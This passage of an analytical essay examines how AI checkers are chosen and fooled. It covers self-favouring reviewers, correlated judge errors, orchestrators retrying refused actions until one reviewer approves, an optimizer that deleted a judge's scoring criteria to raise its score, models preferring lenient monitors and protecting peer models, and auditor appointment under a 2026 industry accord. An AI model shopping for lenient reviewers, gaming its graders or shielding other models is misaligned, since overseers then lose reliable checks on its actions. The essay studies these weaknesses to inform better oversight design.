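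The effect also carried over to decisions. The researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches, kept the cases where this worked, and asked the same models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at nine or ten out of ten in a fresh context, but at zero when the leak was its own action. Large swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

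Naming the author did not cause the bias on its own. In a fresh context, average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch and the conversation also presented it as the model's own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier work, it still scored 0.99. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

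The problem is easy to miss in testing, because a developer may measure 0.99 when a checker reviews another model's code, then get 0.89 when it reviews code it wrote itself.

An agent's bias toward its own work is fairly easy to reduce, because asking for the rating in a fresh context avoids much of it. Claude Code's ordinary subagents start fresh, and Anthropic gives Claude's tendency to prefer its own findings as one reason for using separate agents. A fork would be a worse reviewer, since the work it judged would appear in its context as its own earlier turns. Khullar and colleagues did not test forks, but a fork's position closely resembles their setup in which the work appeared in a previous turn.

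The tasks were short and simple, and not every model showed the bias in every setting. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

A checker given a fresh context is still the same model as the worker. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well AI agents handled customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. This may be due more to similar training, which may lead models to rate the same kinds of answer highly, than to favouritism. Either way, a reviewer from the worker's model family is more likely to approve the worker's actions.

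### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers each catch 90% of bad actions and vote by majority, so a bad action gets through if at least two of them miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the orchestrator creates three identical checkers that always make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%, the same as for one checker.

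The hope that more judges will reach better verdicts goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and all judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how independently AI judges decide. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

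A standard formula converts shared errors into a number of effective votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

On Kohli's main set of questions, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, which should have happened less than once if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Across the three sets of language questions, the panel's accuracy was eight to 22 percentage points below what independent judges should have reached.

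Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible minority views. Kohli also estimated that only about 7% of the shortfall on the main set came from the same questions being hard for all the judges.

Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With an average error rate of 8%, a majority of three independent judges would be wrong 1.8% of the time. The three models' majority was wrong 6.7% of the time, so voting removed only a small part of the error. On a second set of 300 cases, the majority did no better than the average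 judge.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve this. In the same study, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated as those of three Google Gemini models. The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of five smaller, openly available models. Adding those five to a panel of six leading models doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so the most independent panel was not the most accurate.

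Even unrelated models can make the same mistake if they are given the same wrong evidence. Kurni notes that a large majority may then reflect a single error. An orchestrator writes the message that each reviewer starts from, so if it has misunderstood the task, three reviewers may all check the work against the same misunderstanding.

### Asking again after a refusal

Now suppose there is only one checker at a time, but the orchestrator can replace it after each refusal. Each checker still catches 90% of bad actions, independently of the others. The chance that the first five checkers all refuse a bad action is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the action gets through within five tries 41% of the time. Within seven tries, it is more likely than not to get through.

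Independence, which helps a panel, makes things worse here. If every replacement made exactly the same mistakes, a refused action would stay refused and the miss rate would remain 10%. The effect of using varied checkers therefore depends on how many of them have to approve:

| Rule with three checkers | Independent checkers miss | Identical checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 10% |
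| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 10% |
| One approval is enough | 27.1% | 10% |

If an orchestrator can keep replacing its reviewer and stops as soon as one approves, the work needs only one approval, however many reviewers rejected it. It may look as if the work has had several reviews.

An honest orchestrator could easily start retrying refused actions, because checkers also refuse good work. Suppose 5% of actions are bad and the checker refuses 10% of the good ones by mistake. With a single check, the system loses a tenth of its good work, and bad actions make up 0.6% of what passes. With up to five tries, it loses almost no good work, but bad actions make up 2.1% of what passes. Someone who mainly notices the delays would probably think the retries were an improvement.

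The 41% figure also applies only if the orchestrator submits the same action each time. Normally an agent revises its work after a refusal, and the revision may fix the problem or merely bring the work closer to whatever the checker happens to accept.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) draws on months of running systems in which one model, the optimizer, rewrites instructions to get a better score. In an early version, a judge rated software from one to five, and the optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without ratings, and the surrounding software recorded each missing rating as a three. Threes happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual fours and fives, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92,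 and the system adopted the rewrite as the best version.

The improvement was tiny, and most of the reference scores for that test came from another model that Wahi had calibrated against engineers' ratings. Neither point weakens the example much, because a judge without criteria is useless however well it scores. In another case, someone's correct decision had become a wrong label in the data, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match that label.

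Wahi concludes that repeated optimization tends to find a judge's mistakes rather than average them out. His later system let the optimizer revise a rejected proposal up to three times while remembering the earlier objections, and he acknowledges that such a loop can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. These are one practitioner's observations, mostly from tests with fewer than 50 cases, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. In the example of the deleted criteria, rewarding a better score was enough to get the criteria deleted, and no agent needed to want to escape judgement.

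### How orchestrators use the checks they have

A good checker is little use if the orchestrator consults it too late or ignores it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied this in 1,890 tasks, each with an orchestrator and four subagents. One subagent had a harmful goal and the other three served the user. The orchestrator decided whom to consult, who should check the work and who could carry it out. The researchers ran eight orchestrating models in up to three harnesses, the software that runs an agent's tools and passes its messages.

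One harness included tasks in which the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents. When one subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Across all the systems, orchestrators acted on the risky answer in an average of 72% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. The subagents were closer to advisers than to a court, because they could warn the orchestrator but could not stop it.

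The work was checked independently before the system acted in 46.8% of tasks in the OpenCode harness, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw. The rate also varied by model. Within OpenClaw, it was 62.7% for GLM-5.2 and 7.5% for Minimax-M2.5.

The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came later. Once a system had completed a dangerous action, it undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases.

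In mixed groups, orchestrators also gave the subagent from their own model family about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even share. Yet corrections from that family were less effective. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer after 24.0% of same-family corrections, compared with 3.3% of those from other families.

Mao and colleagues built every task around a subagent with a harmful goal, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. They also relied on a language model to judge the runs. Two experts rescored 96 of them, with a third settling disagreements, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with the model's.

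Other evidence on family preference is mixed. In *DecisionBench* (2026), several orchestrators gave work to models from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance. The highest figure, for GPT-5.5, came from only 52 decisions. The benchmark measured which models orchestrators chose to do the work, and they might choose differently when they need a reviewer.

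No published experiment seems to have directly tested what happens when an orchestrator appoints the reviewer of its own work. The closest is *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In that study, most models that could choose their monitor preferred an AI to a human and rarely picked the stricter human options, which the paper interprets as a preference for leniency. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models have protected other models they were asked to evaluate.

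Neither result shows how much worse the work becomes when the agent under review chooses the reviewer. To measure that, researchers could let an orchestrator pick its reviewer in half of the runs, assign one at random in the rest, and count how many bad actions pass review in each half.

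## Proposals to take the choice of checker away from the checked agent

An orchestrator that chooses its own reviewer can keep trying reviewers until one approves. Some designers want to prevent this by building a fixed division of powers into the system, so that the agent doing the work has no say over who judges it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes one of the most detailed schemes. It is meant for agents that belong to different owners and trade work over the internet, where no single company can inspect or command them all. Ruan and Zhang work at the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for such agents.

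AgentCity divides authority among agents, software and people. The agents vote on the rules for each job. These rules become smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts. People settle disputes and punish misconduct. An agent's human owner bears the penalties and can lose a deposit.

Suppose someone wants a market report. An agent proposes a way to divide the work and finds at least five sponsors. The agents debate for up to three rounds and then rank the options, with one vote each and a minimum turnout of 60%. A program checks the winning plan against permanent rules, such as budget limits. Agents then bid for each task. The winner must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its work record before any evaluation, so it can't rewrite the record afterwards. A monitor called the Guardian looks for unusual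 behaviour and can freeze the job. Other checks repeat valuable tasks or send disputed results to people.

A worker in this system can't simply discard a reviewer it dislikes. If its work fails, the agents have to legislate again for that task, and the permanent rules limit them to three such rounds. This is better than unlimited retries, but bad work still gets more than one chance to pass.

### Who picks AgentCity's checkers

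| Checker | Who installs it | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Four "clerk" agents | the founders, at launch | people, through the disputes branch |
| The Guardian monitor | the founders, as part of the procedures | people, who set its thresholds and can lift a freeze |
| The human "Override Panel" | left open in the main text | two-thirds of the panel |

The clerks register agents and their owners, run the debates, supply evidence and turn approved plans into contracts. They can't vote, but one of them publishes performance data before each debate, and a slanted selection of that data could steer the result. A court president who decides which judge hears which case has similar influence. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy, leave corrupted clerks out of their threat analysis, and suggest elected clerks as future work.

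AgentCity says that agents control the work "but not the rules under which they are evaluated". This is mostly true, because people set the deposits, the reputation formula and the thresholds for freezing a job. But the agents' own contracts set each task's deadline and quality threshold, and a majority of agents could agree on an easy threshold. An owner could try to build that majority by registering more agents, which would be a form of packing. AgentCity's main defences against this are the deposit required for each new agent and a detector that flags agents whose rankings of the options are suspiciously similar.

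The Override Panel has at least five members and preferably seven, none of whom may be linked to a participating agent. On a panel of seven, five members must agree to remove a colleague and seize her deposit. This protects members from the agents, who have no vote, but five like-minded members could still remove the other two. The main text does not specify how members are appointed.

Ruan and Zhang also argue that bribing the panel would be economically irrational. Each member's deposit equals the value of the project divided by the number of members, so buying five of the seven would cost at least 71% of that value. But at that price, a briber who could take the whole value would still keep 29% of it. Like Hamilton's answer about buying senators, the calculation also leaves out panel members who already agree with the person who chose them and don't need to be bribed.

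AgentCity's deterrent against cheating depends on the panel too. An owner has a reason to keep an agent honest if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. With a $1,000 deposit and a 60% chance of losing it, cheating for less than $600 doesn't pay. If a friendly panel always lifts the freeze and returns the deposit, the chance of losing it falls to zero, however good the detectors are. The agent's reputation could still suffer, but people acting through the same branch set the reputation formula.

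The panel's greatest power is to amend the system's constitution. No agent can change the founding rules, but people acting through the panel can, including the rules for the clerks and for the panel itself. In Hungary, Fidesz needed two-thirds of parliament to change the constitution and several more years to gain a majority on the court. AgentCity gives both kinds of power to one body. It therefore separates the agents' powers from one another but leaves human power over all three branches with the panel.

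There is a good argument for this, since people need a way to stop a society of agents that goes wrong. But it makes the choice of panel members the most important appointment in the system. Ruan and Zhang accept that if the disputes branch fails and most of the agents are hostile, nothing else in the design would stop those agents.

### What the experiments would test

AgentCity has no main results yet, as the full experiments were still in progress when Ruan and Zhang published the design. Small pilot runs with mock contracts suggested that the setup works. They plan 40 runs with 200 agents each, ranging from no governance to the complete system. Halfway through each run, 15 hostile agents will join, five of which will vote as a bloc. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents under the complete system will finish more than 80% of a project's milestones, compared with under 40% without governance.

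These experiments would barely address the appointment problem. A program that follows fixed rules stands in for the human panel, so nobody can bribe, pack or purge it. The tests also exclude corrupted clerks and dishonest owners. The five hostile voters submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind of collusion to detect.

Even the test of that detector looks too small. The paper predicts that the detector will catch the bloc at least 80% of the time, and plans ten runs to show that it does better than a coin toss. Because the paper corrects for six comparisons, a result counts only if coin tosses would do as well less than 0.83% of the time. Coin tosses would give nine or more detections in ten runs 1.07% of the time, so the detector would have to catch the bloc in all ten. If its true detection rate is 80%, the chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, rather than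 the 55% given in the paper.

### Separate layers, one owner

A month before AgentCity, Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) set out a larger scheme with the same three branches. An independent stage verifies each result before its release, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised autonomous organisation that makes its decisions through programs on a blockchain. Ruan claims that the architecture prevents regulatory capture because overseers and the agents they oversee belong to different institutions. Venezuela's supreme court and its president also belonged to different institutions, but this did not protect the court, because the president's allies could fill its seats. Ruan's supporting case study of a cross-border financial settlement is a worked example of the design, not a trial.

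*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design closer to ordinary computer security, for the systems of a single large organisation. Suppose an agent wants to change a price. The layer where agents plan their work can only propose the change. A governance layer checks whether written policy allows it, and if so, a security layer issues a digital permit. A gate in front of the pricing system blocks any request without a valid permit, so the agent gains nothing by finding a more sympathetic reviewer.

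Goujon, an engineer at IBM, says the design guarantees that every action the gate admits carries a verified permit, provided that the gate covers every route to the target and nobody has stolen the keys. Goujon also argues, without proof, that the governance layer is the only layer that can widen what agents may do on its own, as long as it receives sound information. The book reports no measurements.

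This makes the governance layer the main target for anyone trying to defeat the checks, because whoever writes its policies can permit anything. In a company's own system, the company writes them. Most businesses would want this arrangement, since they are trying to control their agents, not restrain themselves. Of the three designs, Goujon's is probably the most useful to a company with a badly behaved agent, but it offers the least protection against misconduct by the company itself.

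### What developers tell models that judge models

A fixed structure would matter less if AI checkers judged honestly no matter who had chosen them, and developers try to train their models to do this. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, without special leniency. Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to join other AIs in unsafe behaviour and to report such behaviour to the people in charge. If an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved.

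The same document gives Claude roughly the position of a user or business customer towards the agents it directs. A reviewing subagent therefore takes instructions from the orchestrator whose work it should judge strictly. Claude may refuse harmful instructions, so a reviewer doesn't have to approve dangerous work. But an instruction to check only the formatting of some code seems harmless, and a reviewer that follows it will miss any security hole.

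OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives tool output no authority by default. If a reviewer's objection arrives as tool output, the model may consider it but doesn't have to follow it. Like the warning header in Claude Code, this is a sensible defence against hostile text, but it leaves the reviewer able only to advise.

Both companies' rules cover how a model should behave once it is part of such a system. They don't settle who should choose the checker. Training also does not always produce the behaviour a developer asks for. Khullar and colleagues found models rating their own actions too generously without being told to.

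### Judges and AI checkers

An AI checker lacks the tenure that Madison relied on to make judges independent. It may exist for only a few minutes, and whoever controls it can rewrite its instructions before the next task. A government can choose a judge for her opinions but can't change those opinions afterwards. Judges sometimes rule against the people who chose them, as Brett Kavanaugh did in the Federal Reserve case and several of Fidesz's appointees did in August 2026.

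Judges also have reasons to resist the government that appointed them, because they have reputations among other lawyers and many expect to outlast that government. A checker that an agent starts for one task has neither reason to resist the agent, and it may be a copy of the agent with the same blind spots. In these respects, the comparison with courts makes AI checkers look safer than they are, because an agent can control a checker with much less effort than a government needs to capture a court.

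The same ease of control can help a developer who wants strict checking. A checker needs no salary or career protection, and its developer can test it before giving it any power. Suppose it catches all 300 bad actions planted in a test. A checker that missed 1% of such actions would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the real miss rate on similar actions is probably below 1%. A parliament could not put a nominee through 300 trial cases. But the test result applies only to the version tested, and real misconduct may look different from the planted actions.

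Capture should also be easier to detect in AI systems than in courts. In Hungary, a count of rulings for and against the government couldn't separate the effect of new judges from that of new constitutional rules. Someone investigating an AI system could give the old checker and its replacement the same thousand actions under the same rules and count how often their decisions differ.

An AI checker is also easier to restore than a judge. Most of the judges whom Hungary forced to retire in 2012 never returned to their old posts, but a developer can restore a saved checker exactly as it was. This works only if someone keeps the old versions and the records where the agent can't alter them.

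Perhaps the most useful difference between governments and software is what happens when the checker is missing. A government's decisions usually stand until a court overturns them, so the Venezuelan government benefited when the country's second-highest court had too few judges to sit. Software can reverse this default by requiring a permit for every risky action, so that disabling the checker blocks those actions. This causes delays, and people may turn off the permit requirement if mistaken refusals block too much good work.

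For many systems, someone other than the agent, such as an outside company, can choose the checker, set its instructions, collect the evidence and hold the passwords the agent needs to act. This would take some computing time and setup, but far fewer resources than an independent court. The agent could still persuade or mislead the checker but couldn't replace it.

All these advantages go to whoever controls the system, usually its developer or a business customer. That is fine when the purpose is to restrain the agent, because its owner normally wants to catch bad actions. The checker is more like a president's inspector general than a court, since it works only as long as the person in charge wants to know what is wrong. A developer in a hurry to release a model could use the same control to weaken the checker, in which case someone else would have to check the developer.

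### Who appoints the last checker

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, was an attempt to provide an outside check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its four layers. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors then receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

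The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also likened it to "a constitution". Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a clause under which each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The clause sets no procedure for choosing the auditor, which leaves the choice to the company, and it does not protect the auditor from dismissal.

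Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

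*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies agreed on in early December. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December but has until 31 January 2027 to put its minimum internal standards for safety controls in place. The companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls being audited. In AgentCity, by contrast, the agents have no say over most of the rules for judging them.

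Anthropic had picked Accenture for outside safety evaluations ten days before the accord (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Accenture may do the job well, but the clause on auditors doesn't stop a company that dislikes its auditor's findings from hiring another firm, much as an orchestrator can start another reviewer. Unlike an AI checker, an audit firm has a reputation to protect, and dismissing one after a critical report could embarrass the company. But the firm's most likely future clients are other AI companies, which may prefer a lenient auditor.

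That clause gives the auditor no power to stop a release. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information for others to act on, and here members of the company's own board receive it first. Shareholders normally elect those directors, so a founder who holds most of the votes can decide who sits on the supposedly independent committee.

A weak audit may be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company that chose both the auditor and the scope could cite a favourable report in its defence when something later went wrong.

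The government could choose the auditors instead, but someone also appoints the government's officials. In financial auditing, the chain of appointments is long. A listed company's board hires an audit firm, and in 2002 Congress created a regulator to inspect such firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the regulator's members, and the president appoints the commissioners. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, he can probably dismiss the commissioners at will. Voters choose the president, but they have many other things to consider when they do. The current president wants American companies to lead in AI and has said that they should police themselves.

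Dividing the powers over the auditor among parties that want different things would be better than adding one more checker at the top, which only moves the problem. A checker that nobody could remove would be open to Brutus's complaint about judges. A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms and assign one to each company at random for a fixed term. The companies could pay for the audits through a common fund, and a firm could lose its assignment early only for published reasons. The accord leaves room for future legislation, so Congress could require all of this. Someone would still decide which firms belonged on the list, but no company could be sure of getting the firm it wanted.
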